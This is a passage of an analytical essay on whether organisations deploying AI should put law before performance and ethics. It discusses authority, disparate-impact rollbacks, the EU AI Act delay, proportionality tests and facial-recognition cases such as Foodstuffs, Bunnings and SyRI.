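In *Soft ethics*, the philosopher Floridi (2018) divides ethics in a way that fits this rule. *Hard ethics* concerns what is right or wrong regardless of the law, and people rely on it when they make new laws or challenge old ones, for example by campaigning for a ban on police facial recognition. *Soft ethics* concerns what an organisation should do beyond what the law requires, as when a police force could lawfully scan the crowd outside a clinic but decides not to.

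Floridi says soft ethics is useful when the law gives no simple answer, when competing values need balancing, or when an organisation can do more than the law demands. He expects it to work well in the EU in particular. That limit matters because going a little beyond the law is good enough only if the law itself is reasonably good, and under a bad law people need hard ethics first.

### Reasons for putting law first

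One democratic argument for putting the legal verdict first is that legislation lets people who disagree about what is acceptable reach a common decision. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) want developers to design AI systems that follow the law. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, they point out that citizens can lobby legislators and comment on proposed rules, and that many official decisions must come with reasons. By contrast, a company's ethics board usually answers only to the company.

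Law also makes conduct more predictable and treatment more equal. If each hospital followed its own ethics instead, two patients with the same illness could have different privacy rights depending on which hospital treated them. An organisation that decides for itself whether it deserves an exception to the law also usually benefits from granting one.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more exact account of legitimate authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). An authority is normally legitimate for you if following its directives would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than deciding for yourself would. Its directives then replace your own weighing of those reasons, rather than adding another reason to weigh.

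An invented example shows why putting the legal verdict first can make sense. Suppose the law gives the right answer for 80% of medical AI systems, a hospital's own judgment is right for 70%, and their errors are unrelated. The law alone is right for 24% of systems (0.8 × 0.3), and the hospital alone is right for 14% (0.2 × 0.7). The law is therefore right in 63% of their disagreements, even though the hospital is convinced that the law is wrong.

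But if the hospital's judgment were right 90% of the time, the law would be right in only 31% of the disagreements. Raz accepted this consequence. He thought the law's authority varies from person to person, that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, and that there is no general obligation to obey the law. His theory alone therefore doesn't support an absolute rule.

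The best reply is that organisations are bad at judging what kind of expertise they have. The Copenhagen emergency service and Amsterdam both had good reasons to expect a benefit that their trials did not show. Even a hospital with excellent judgment may do better by following common rules on patient records, because patients move between hospitals and need to know what will happen to their data.

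### Unjust laws and outdated laws

The most serious objection is that some laws are unjust. Kolt and colleagues accept that an AI system should not carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and the same must apply to an organisation. They find other cases less clear, such as a tax law that harms a minority with too little political power to change it. If developers or their systems choose which laws to follow, they may undermine the equal application of law. One possible standard for judging laws is international human rights law, which applies even where a country's own laws violate it.

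Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and large ones helps limit the exception. The sum of thirty numbers can be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing, while a tiny error can be obvious, as when the total is a whole number although exactly one of the thirty has a decimal fraction. An organisation that disregards only clearly mistaken laws does not have to reconsider every law it dislikes. A law that ordered hospitals to turn away one ethnic group would be a clear mistake, but a privacy law that gives slightly too much weight to consent and too little to research would not be, even if it caused more deaths.

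Law also lags behind technology, though old laws often apply to new machines. For example, the right to private life that Edward Bridges relied on comes from a 1950 convention. Where the law does have a gap, it helps that the rule is one-sided, because the absence of a ban gives nobody a reason to proceed. Hospitals that bought the first sepsis alarm could have tested it on their own patients without waiting for a regulator to require it. This reply is weaker when an old law blocks something new and useful, because then the delay harms patients.

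### Uncertain laws and different laws

Putting the legal verdict first requires a yes or a no, but lawyers can often give only an estimate. South Wales Police had a court ruling in its favour for 11 months before the Court of Appeal reversed it. An organisation can handle some of this doubt by demanding more legal certainty when a mistake would do more harm, and by looking for a design that is lawful on every plausible reading of the law. For example, a clinic that doesn't know whether it may send photographs of moles to a manufacturer can analyse them on its own computers while it asks the regulator.

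Laws differ between places too. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates for the law that should govern an AI system, including the law where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer is based and where the affected people live. The law where the affected people live has the strongest democratic claim, because they are the most likely to have a say in making it. If that law governs, different verdicts in different countries don't count against the rule, because they reflect different publics' choices.

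A company can still exploit differences between countries' laws by moving a risky trial to a country with weaker rules. It obeys the law, but the patients there face the same danger as patients at home would have. Soft ethics can set one standard for all countries, unless one country requires what another forbids.

### The US retreat from disparate impact

The legal verdict on a system can also change while the system stays the same. In the United States this has happened with liability for disparate impact, or unintended unequal effects. The law never prohibited every such effect. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a complainant generally needs extensive statistics to show that a particular practice caused significant harm to a protected group. If the practice has a legitimate goal, the complainant must also show that a less discriminatory alternative would achieve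 it.

President Trump signed an executive order against this liability in April 2025. The order's stated goal is to eliminate the liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in *Trump’s Executive Order*, a critique by the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition. The president told agencies to give such cases low priority and told the attorney general to begin repealing the regulations behind them.

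Many agencies had followed by late 2026. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program lists the departments of transportation, the interior, commerce and agriculture, besides justice and health, as having removed disparate impact from their Title VI rules. The Education Department dropped the standard in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, gave up bringing disparate impact cases (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* covers its reasons). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

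The Justice Department explained in the Federal Register that it wanted to follow the statute more closely, avoid constitutional problems and reduce compliance costs. The constitutional argument is that a company afraid of liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to prevent them. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the department's Office of Legal Counsel used this argument in June against the EEOC's guidelines. The office would keep liability only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

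Critics answer that a test of intent misses policies that unintentionally prolong the effects of past discrimination. The American health-risk score would probably have passed such a test. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) notes that the Justice Department still accepts data on unequal outcomes as a possible sign of intent. That helps when an organisation is hiding its motives, but not when it has made an honest mistake.

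The legal verdict on a lending model can change overnight even if the model doesn't. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, while a second model would approve 60% and 50% with the same default rate. On 20 July, the regulator could have treated the lender's refusal to switch as discrimination. From 21 July, it would have needed evidence of intent, even though the lender's model still approved 100 fewer of every 1,000 Black applicants than the second model would have.

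The new verdict may not last either. The CFPB argues that the credit statute, unlike the Fair Housing Act, never allowed disparate-impact claims (Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*). The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and others sued in May, and NFHA (2026) argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. The plaintiffs include companies that help lenders find bias in machine-learning models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Those companies know the subject well, but they could lose customers if lenders no longer have to look for bias. Consumer Finance Monitor explains that the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so lenders must follow the revised rule unless the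 court sets it aside.

Courts had settled much less than agencies by late 2026. In employment, disparate-impact liability is written into the statute, so it remains unless Congress or the Supreme Court removes it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* explains. Some local laws, such as New York City's, also recognise it (Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump signs executive order regarding disparate impact liability*). Title VI is different because private individuals could not sue over disparate impact even before the change, so nobody can enforce it there once federal agencies stop. The Supreme Court is due to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a dispute about school admissions, and the case could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

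A lender that puts law first may keep the first model for now, but it still needs an ethical justification for doing so. If it switches only to narrow the racial gap, officials who regard that as deciding by race may object. In this example, the lender also has a commercial reason to switch, because the second model finds more customers who are equally likely to repay.

### The delay in Europe

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for more practical reasons. Those for stand-alone systems will start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The preamble to the amendment cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which together threatened to raise companies' costs significantly. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* also presents the change as a source of legal certainty, innovation and growth. Predictability is one reason to put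 law first, and companies can hardly plan to meet a requirement before they know what it means.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that the delay will expose people to potentially harmful systems for longer without the Act's rules on risk management, human oversight and accuracy. It also warns that reopening laws before they apply would set a precedent, with powerful companies treating that period as a second chance to weaken them. EU data protection authorities had listed the delay among their concerns (Addleshaw Goddard (2026)), and Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, from a coalition, asked lawmakers to reject the whole amendment.

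On procedure, AlgorithmWatch complains of weak evidence, too little public consultation and no proper impact assessment. Such defects matter because the democratic argument for obeying a law depends on how lawmakers made it. They don't invalidate the delay, since the European Parliament and the Council adopted it the same way they had adopted the Act. The US Justice Department's position is weaker on this point, because the department used an exception to skip public comment. The CFPB at least published a proposal five months before its final rule.

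The delay also benefits companies that start selling early. Suppose a provider lawfully sells one copy of a program for ranking job applicants to a private employer in November 2027. It may keep selling that type and model after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* therefore predicts that providers will rush non-compliant systems to market. A significant redesign ends the exemption, so a provider that wants to fix a bias might have to meet all the new requirements.

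### Ethics washing

Until the duties apply, European providers can follow many of them voluntarily. Some critics dismiss voluntary commitments as ethics washing, a way to avoid binding law. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 guidelines, made this charge the same year. He complained that after pressure from industry, the group had given up its "red lines", uses of AI that it would have declared unacceptable. His examples included autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens.

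Floridi's definitions partly answer this objection. Soft ethics starts after legal compliance, so a company that offers ethics instead of obeying the law is not practising it. But the definition alone does not exclude a company that obeys every current law and publishes admirable principles while lobbying against the next law.

A better reply is that voluntary principles can lead to binding ones. The AI Act banned some forms of social scoring five years after Metzinger's complaint, although it does not cover military systems. Elettra Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) also defends moral philosophy against critics who dismiss it because companies misuse its language. Without moral philosophy, people would have no basis for calling a lawful system wrong or saying that a law needs changing.

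Outsiders can judge a promise more easily when it is specific and requires some sacrifice. A lender that says it "values fairness" commits itself to very little, but if it keeps publishing its approval rates by group after the law no longer requires it, outsiders can check those rates.

### When the law forbids a system that would help

An organisation that believes the law is blocking a beneficial system can often ask for permission first. EU data protection law requires organisations to consult the regulator before they start if an impact assessment shows a high risk that they can't reduce. The Royal Free instead handed over the records first and learned the regulator's view afterwards.

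Another possibility is a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which a provider develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. The AI Act requires EU countries to set up sandboxes, and the amendment moved the deadline to August 2027. Under Article 57 of the Act, authorities do not fine a provider that follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but the provider remains liable for any damage it causes. EU rules also provide for data protection authorities to take part when a project uses personal data, and allow an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies.

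A regulatory sandbox lets a provider collect evidence about a system under outside supervision. It does not lift an outright ban, and admission does not establish that the system is lawful or useful. The people in the test still bear some of the risk.

If neither route works, the organisation can press for legal reform, which is hard ethics in Floridi's sense. It should publish its evidence and disclose what it stands to gain. Reform can be too slow for patients who are ill today, but it can happen within a year. The European Commission proposed the AI Act amendment in November 2025, and it was in force by July 2026.

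The remaining option is to break the law openly. Martin Luther King Jr. argued in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963) that a person who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty. The philosopher John Rawls added in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that normal political appeals should have failed first. One could argue that because most people now admire King's campaign, a hospital may also break a bad law to save lives.

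The comparison with civil disobedience is poor, mainly because the institution would shift the consequences onto other people. King went to jail himself, and protesters at segregated lunch counters risked their own safety. A company can pass a fine on to its customers or shareholders, and a public hospital pays from a budget meant for patients. A hospital that runs a forbidden system also puts its patients at risk, perhaps without their knowledge. Civil disobedience gives a voice to people whom politicians ignore, but large institutions already have lawyers and access to ministers. Public bodies have a further difficulty because their powers come from the law. A police force that ignored a privacy law it considered foolish would struggle to explain why anyone else should obey the laws it enforces.

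These objections are weaker when an institution refuses to do harm. A hospital that won't hand over records to a government that is persecuting a minority exposes nobody to an untested system, and the government's mistake is clear. They are also weaker in an emergency, and many legal systems excuse some breaches that prevent a greater harm. But a hospital that plans to use a program for the next five years has time to ask for permission first.

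Individual employees are closer to King's situation. A data scientist who refuses to work on a system, or a caseworker who publicly refuses to use it, acts on conscience and may lose their job for it.

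## Can a proportionality test weigh all three together?

Even when the law comes first, performance and ethics can affect the legal verdict, because some laws require judges or officials to weigh evidence about a system's performance and some ethical considerations. They usually do so with a *proportionality test*, which courts use to decide whether a government had good enough reasons to interfere with a right. Benefits weighed in the test do not excuse other legal breaches, which is why South Wales Police passed it in the Bridges case and still lost.

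### The four steps

Suppose a council wants to analyse benefit claimants' bank records to find overpayments. A court first considers whether the council has a *legitimate aim*. Saving public money and sparing people later debts would both qualify. Few public bodies fail this step, and evidence about the software hardly matters yet.

It matters at the next step, *suitability*, which requires the system to contribute to the aim. If the software picks out claims no better than random selection would, the council is reading people's bank records for nothing and fails this step. A good accuracy score helps the council but may not be enough, since the Copenhagen alerts were accurate and still brought no measurable benefit. However, even a small contribution meets the requirement.

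The court then considers *necessity*, which is whether a milder measure would work as well. Say that 1,000 checks guided by bank records find 60 overpayments. If 1,000 checks guided by payslips also find 60, the council does not need the bank records. If the payslip checks find only 55, the result depends on the court's version of the test. In the strict version, a milder measure must be equally effective, so the council passes. British judges ask whether the milder measure would *unacceptably* compromise the aim, and they might decide that missing five overpayments is acceptable, in which case the council fails.

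The last step is *balancing*, where the court compares the benefit with the intrusion. Checking payslips would find 55 of the 60 overpayments anyway, so the fair comparison is between the other five and the reading of everybody's bank records.

In European human rights law, these steps come from the clauses that let governments limit rights. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows an interference with private life only if it is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights interprets this as requiring a pressing social need and a fair balance, and often doesn't separate the steps. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions proportionality explicitly.

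Most organisations meet the test earlier, in data protection law. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, and the assessment must cover whether the use is necessary and proportionate. The organisation that wants the system therefore usually does the first weighing, when it can only forecast the benefit.

### Alexy's weight formula

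In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy set out the balancing step as a formula:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the case for the system and the bottom line the case against it. *I* is the seriousness of what is at stake, meaning how much people would lose without the system on the top line and how badly it intrudes on them on the bottom. *A* is the abstract weight of each value, meaning its importance apart from the case at hand. Life, for instance, has more than convenience. *R* is the reliability of the evidence for each side's claims. If W is above 1, the case for the system outweighs the case against it.

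Alexy grades seriousness as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Reliability is 1 for something certain, 1/2 for something plausible and 1/4 for something merely not evidently false. If the two values have equal abstract weights, *A* cancels out. The table compares a serious benefit with a moderate intrusion that is certain to happen.

| Evidence for the benefit | Benefit | Intrusion | Result |
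|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | The system loses |
| Plausible but incomplete | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | A tie |
| A sound measurement | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 | The system wins |

The same system can therefore be disproportionate before a trial and proportionate after it, even if its promised benefit hasn't changed. Alexy thinks judges should leave the choice to the legislature when there is a tie.

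A measurement helps the case for the system only if it confirms the benefit. If the trial finds a light benefit where the developers had forecast a serious one, the benefit side scores 1 × 1, the same as the forecast, because the smaller benefit cancels out the gain from better evidence.

Multiplication also reduces a promised benefit's score when the evidence for it is weak, in this case to a quarter. In a weighted sum, the benefit would keep its full score however little evidence supported it. Alexy's scale stops at 4, so developers can't keep offsetting the reduction by promising ever larger benefits.

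### A benefit that the court could not check

Missing evidence decided the first major court case about a digital welfare system. The Dutch government used System Risk Indication, or SyRI, to look for possible benefit fraud by linking up to 17 categories of personal data, including employment, debts, education and health insurance. Officials used it especially in poorer neighbourhoods. They kept the algorithm and its risk indicators secret so that nobody could learn to evade them.

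A coalition of campaign groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and did not rule out using new technology for it. But as Social Europe explains, the secrecy prevented anyone from checking whether the government had struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life. The judges also worried that the system might discriminate by social class or migrant status, but they could not check this either.

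The government lost because it had to justify the interference and gave the court too little to verify. The court did not find that SyRI failed to detect fraud or that it discriminated. If the campaigners had needed to prove harm instead, the secrecy would have protected the government. A government that fears evasion has a reason to withhold its indicators from the public, but it could show them in confidence to judges or an independent auditor.

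### New Zealand's supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island, which franchises more than 300 supermarkets, produced a measurement by trialling facial recognition in 25 stores between 8 February and 7 September 2024. It used the technology to spot people who had previously been violent, abusive or caught stealing there. It ran the trial because Michael Webster, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, had asked for evidence that the technology was justified, according to his office's *Privacy Commissioner to keep a close eye on Foodstuffs North Island*.

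The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, often of the same customers, and produced 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches (Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*). That is about one alert for every 130,000 scans. Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial, estimated that the cameras reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%, or around 100 events. In Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024), the firm's director attributes about half of the reduction to staff who approached repeat offenders and the rest to deterrence.

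Webster concluded in June 2025 that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) describes the intrusion as high, because the cameras captured every visitor's face, but says the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. Stores deleted nearly all the images within a minute and did not share their watchlists. Staff had to check a match before acting on it. Webster accepted that the cameras had reduced harmful behaviour but urged "a degree of caution". The software came from overseas and its makers had not trained it on New Zealand's population, so he could not be sure it was fair to Māori and Pacific people.

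### How good was the evidence?

The trial had a comparison group, which makes it much stronger evidence than the arrest totals that the police cite in London. But the company did not choose the stores at random. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen's critical guest post for a civil liberties group, cites passages of the inquiry report that describe stores without cameras losing interest and reporting less regularly. The evaluators then changed their method partway through and looked at how outcomes changed over time.

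Patchy reporting could make the cameras look less useful than they were. If the comparison stores stopped recording some incidents, their figures would seem to improve. Deterrence could cause the opposite error. If an offender avoids a store with cameras and goes to a comparison store instead, the first store records one incident fewer and the second records one more. The comparison then shifts by two incidents in the cameras' favour, although the total number of incidents has not changed.

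It is also unclear what "serious harm" means. If 100 events were 16% of the total, the evaluators must have expected about 625 events in the 25 stores. Yet Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* notes that the company had reported only 130 cases of assault or abuse across all its stores in an earlier six-month period. The trial must have counted a much wider range of behaviour, recorded it much more thoroughly, or both.

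According to interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets*, the inquiry report recorded physical violence in 12 of 85 incidents in the first half of the trial and 1 of 48 in the second. If the 13 violent incidents had been spread at random among all 133, the second half would have had one or none only about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop. But the cameras were running in both halves, so the figures do not compare stores with and without them, and something else may have changed.

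The company claims to have been right "over 98% of the time", but mistakes are harder to count than that suggests. Only 69% of the alerts were confirmed matches, although some of the others may have been correct alerts that nobody followed up. Scarlatti found nine cases in which staff approached the wrong person, or about one in a hundred approaches. Staff asked two of the nine to leave. One widely reported victim was a Māori woman in Rotorua, whom staff banned although she had shown them identification. Sagen counts 117 possible failures in checking alerts, but in 104 of these the notes were merely incomplete or unclear. Foodstuffs did not record the ethnicity of the people its staff misidentified, so the trial cannot settle whether Webster's worry about bias is justified.

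Later results offer some support. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives the evaluator's estimates of a 13% reduction in serious harmful behaviour, 23% in shoplifting and 31% in breaches of bans from the start of the trial to July 2026. An effect that has lasted more than two years is probably not due only to the novelty of the cameras. But these estimates still come from one evaluator and the same group of stores. Repeat offenders committed 58% of recorded incidents in those stores, compared with 47% across all the company's stores, so the cameras may achieve less elsewhere. Foodstuffs South Island nevertheless relied on the North Island result when it assessed its own trial in Christchurch (Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*).

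The evidence makes a modest reduction plausible but does not establish its size. On Alexy's scale, that would be a reliability of 1/2. If preventing violence is a serious benefit and scanning every customer is a moderate intrusion, both sides score 2. The benefit outweighs the intrusion if the safeguards make the intrusion light, but not if it remains serious. Webster's conclusion therefore depended at least as much on his view of the safeguards as on the 16%.

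### Bunnings and Kmart in Australia

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, used facial recognition in more than 60 stores between 2018 and 2021, partly to identify repeat offenders. Australian law requires consent to collect biometric information, with some exceptions. One applies if a company reasonably believes that it needs to collect the information to deal with unlawful activity.

Carly Kind, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, decided in 2024 that Bunnings did not qualify. She called the cameras "the most intrusive option" and found that they disproportionately interfered with the privacy of everyone who entered (*Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, from her regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, or OAIC). In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal reversed her on this point. According to the OAIC, the tribunal endorsed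 the considerations she had used: whether the cameras were suitable and effective, whether milder alternatives existed, and whether the use was proportionate.

Kind and the tribunal applied the same test but disagreed, largely because the tribunal required less of Bunnings. KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, a law firm's account, explains that Bunnings needed only reasonable grounds for believing the cameras were necessary, not proof that they were. The tribunal held that this belief was "reasonably open" to Bunnings. It also read "necessary" as more than helpful but less than indispensable, whereas Kind had argued that it meant "essential" (Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*).

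The evidence of benefit was weaker than in New Zealand. Panichi (2026), in *Lowest prices were just the beginning*, reports that a Bunnings witness conceded at the hearing that the cameras had brought no visible decline in incidents. Kind's barrister suggested that in one two-month period the system had produced sixteen false matches and no correct ones. Pinsent Masons notes that the tribunal did hear evidence of reduced theft and safer staff. But by KWM's account, Bunnings' belief that the system was suitable was supported by the large number of matches and alerts. Those show that the cameras recognised people, which is closer to evidence of accuracy than of benefit in use.

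Both retailers also passed the necessity step partly because of how they described their aim. The tribunal accepted that the problem was known repeat offenders rather than retail crime in general, and no other security measure could identify them in the same way. Foodstuffs' 2026 assessment likewise rejects guards, better store layouts and weapon detection because none of them allows stores to "proactively identify" previous offenders. Extra guards are a real alternative if the aim is to reduce violence rather than to recognise faces at the door, and a trial could compare them with facial recognition. Neither company ran one, although Sagen reports that most of the New Zealand shoppers surveyed preferred more security staff in principle.

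The tribunal still upheld Kind's findings that Bunnings had failed to tell customers properly about the cameras, describe them in its privacy policy and carry out a structured risk assessment. The cameras' benefits did not excuse those breaches. Kind did not appeal, and in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* she told retailers to treat the ruling as a case study, not as permission to use similar cameras.

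Kind also ruled against Kmart, another retail chain, in August 2025. Kmart had scanned everyone who entered 28 stores between 2020 and 2022 to catch people making fraudulent refund claims. She found that the system was of limited use, that Kmart had less intrusive options and that the scanning was disproportionate. The tribunal is reviewing that decision too, with hearings due in early 2027 (the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*). Kmart can now argue that its belief was reasonable, but its claim is weaker than Bunnings's was because refund fraud is less serious and injures nobody.

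| | Foodstuffs North Island | Bunnings | Kmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Stop repeat offenders, especially violent ones | Stop repeat offenders, especially violent ones | Stop refund fraud |
| Stores | 25 | More than 60 | 28 |
| Evidence of benefit | Estimated 16% reduction in serious harm | Matches, alerts and staff testimony; no visible decline in incidents | Limited use, according to Kind |
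| Was the use proportionate? | Yes (regulator, 2025) | No (regulator, 2024); reasonable to believe so (tribunal, 2026) | No (regulator, 2025); under review |

### Can anyone compare privacy with safety?

Some critics think that balancing such different interests is impossible. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1988 that it was like judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Alexy's formula seems to need a common unit, and privacy and safety do not have one.

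Joseph Raz, whose account of authority supports putting law first, gave a way to test whether two options can be compared. Suppose a hospital must choose between a design that protects privacy well and one that finds more cancers, and judges neither to be better. If the two are exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as finding one extra cancer a year, should make that design better. If the hospital still can't say which is better after that improvement, the designs were not equal. Raz called such options *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

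Alexy replies that judges compare how badly privacy and safety would each be harmed in a particular case, rather than the two values as such. They do so from the standpoint of one constitution that protects both. He gives the example of health warnings on tobacco. The warnings interfere only lightly with a manufacturer's freedom to do business, while smoking is a serious danger to health, and hardly anyone needs a common unit to see which matters more.

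That reply works for lopsided cases but not for close ones. The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a middle position, in which two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options *on a par*. A brilliant painter and a brilliant composer may be on a par, while both are clearly better than a bad painter. If close cases about AI are like this, the test can rule out poor systems but can't settle the choice among the rest, so someone has to make that choice and be accountable for it.

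### Are the numbers real?

Alexy's numbers are less exact than they look. Nothing in law or nature makes a serious intrusion four times as bad as a light one, and the choice of scale can decide a case. The table below repeats the earlier example, which weighs a serious benefit, supported by plausible evidence (1/2), against a moderate intrusion that is certain.

| Light, moderate, serious | Benefit | Intrusion | Result |
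|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 2 | The system loses |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2 | A tie |
| 1, 3, 9 | 4.5 | 3 | The system wins |

Alexy prefers a scale that doubles because he thinks intrusions become increasingly hard to justify as they grow. He also treats the numbers as an illustration of how judges reason, not as a measurement. The other two results hold on all three scales. The system fails the test when the evidence is only a forecast and passes when it is a sound measurement. The numbers are least reliable when the evidence is middling, as it is in the Foodstuffs trial.

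Even without numbers, the formula can show whether a dispute is about *R*, which another trial could raise, or about *I*, which a trial may not settle.

### Deference to expected benefits

Courts often give organisations the benefit of the doubt about whether a measure will work, as the tribunal did for Bunnings. Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC what you may have missed* calls the tribunal's approach more permissive than that of the regulator, which had seemed to want proof. This risks giving a hoped-for benefit the same weight as a measured one, even though the intrusion is certain from the first day.

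Judges have decent reasons for some deference. They have little expertise in retail crime or emergency medicine, and a strict demand for proof would block every new system, since nobody can measure a system's benefit in use before it is used. Gathering even the New Zealand evidence took 226 million scans.

Alexy answers that the more serious the intrusion, the more certain the evidence for it has to be. For a new system, this favours small trials with a comparison group and a date on which permission ends. Webster's demand for evidence came close to this, but the 25 stores kept their cameras on after the trial while he was still evaluating the results. It would have been better to decide in advance what result would make the company switch them off.

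### Small intrusions on many people

When a court considers one claimant at a time, as in the Bridges case, it will usually see a brief scan as a minor harm. If it judged every customer in the 25 supermarkets separately, it would never find a large harm, no matter how many customers were scanned.

Adding up the scans is also a problem, because the result depends on how bad one scan is, and no study could determine that. The Foodstuffs trial made about 2.3 million scans for each serious event it is estimated to have prevented. If one scan is a millionth as bad as such an event, the scans outweigh the benefit by more than two to one, but if it is a ten-millionth as bad, the benefit outweighs the scans by more than four to one.

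Some philosophers also reject adding up harms across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as strong as his. By that reasoning, a shop worker whom a customer threatens with a hammer has a stronger complaint than any number of people whose scans are deleted. The woman in Rotorua also has a stronger complaint than they do, and a court that compares only the worker with the ordinary shopper leaves her out.

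Courts can take scale into account without adding up the individual scans. In 2018 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that police cameras that read number plates interfere with the rights of every driver they check, even those whose data the system deletes immediately. The judges treated the interference as more serious because it affected so many innocent people. In Alexy's terms, scanning a crowd could then count as a moderate or serious interference although each scan is light. That rating is still a judgment, but someone has to make it openly.

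A proportionality test still covers only one system at a time. If ten retailers in a town each pass the test, residents may be unable to buy food or tools without a face scan, and no court will have considered whether that combined effect is acceptable.

### What the test leaves out

The test begins with an interference with a right, so a court has nothing to weigh when a harm affects no legally protected right. For example, nobody invaded the privacy of the Black patients who missed out on places in an American care programme, and they may have no claim where discrimination law covers only intentional discrimination. Other harms fall on no particular person, as when doctors lose a skill because software now does the work that maintained it.

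The necessity step also compares only ways of reaching the same aim. Amsterdam's councillors wondered whether the money for Smart Check could have paid for staff to contact residents in person. A court would not normally consider that, because a lawful and proportionate system can still be a poor use of public money.

A larger gap is that the test does not automatically apply to private companies. The European Convention binds governments, so a customer can't sue a shop directly under Article 8. Companies face something like the test when a statute imposes it, as the privacy laws of Australia and New Zealand do. European data protection law similarly requires a company that relies on its "legitimate interests" to use personal data to check that people's rights do not override those interests. Because these laws cover personal information, a company that uses AI to close a branch or raise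 the rent across a neighbourhood may do great harm without using personal data, and it would not have to show a court that the benefit justified the harm.

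## How do existing assessments handle disagreement, and who decides?

When no court has to weigh a system's benefits against its harms, the organisation that wants the system must weigh them, along with anyone it asks for an assessment. Governments, researchers and engineers have developed several methods for doing this. Most are good at collecting objections, but they differ in what happens to those objections afterwards. Four questions help to compare them: does the method reveal disagreement, can a failure on one part stop the system, who decides, and what would reopen the decision?

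*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that better testing can't resolve all of these disagreements. An organisation also has to decide who performs the assessment, how much variation in the results it will accept, and how outsiders can challenge its reasons.

### Z-Inspection in Copenhagen

Researchers led by Roberto Zicari developed Z-Inspection to put the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines into practice. Its three phases are set up, assess and resolve. Zicari and colleagues used it to examine cardiac arrest software that Copenhagen's emergency service was already using routinely.

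In the set-up phase, the organisers check the experts for conflicts of interest, choose a team and agree on what to examine. The Copenhagen team included doctors, lawyers, philosophers, engineers and patient representatives. It excluded the company that built the software and did not sign a confidentiality agreement with it. This kept the company's interests out of the assessment but also left the experts unable to inspect the model, although they reproduced the randomised trial's results from an anonymised dataset. Two of the researchers who had run the trial also co-wrote the assessment, so it was not fully independent of the emergency service. Zicari and colleagues call their work a self-assessment made jointly with the system's owner.

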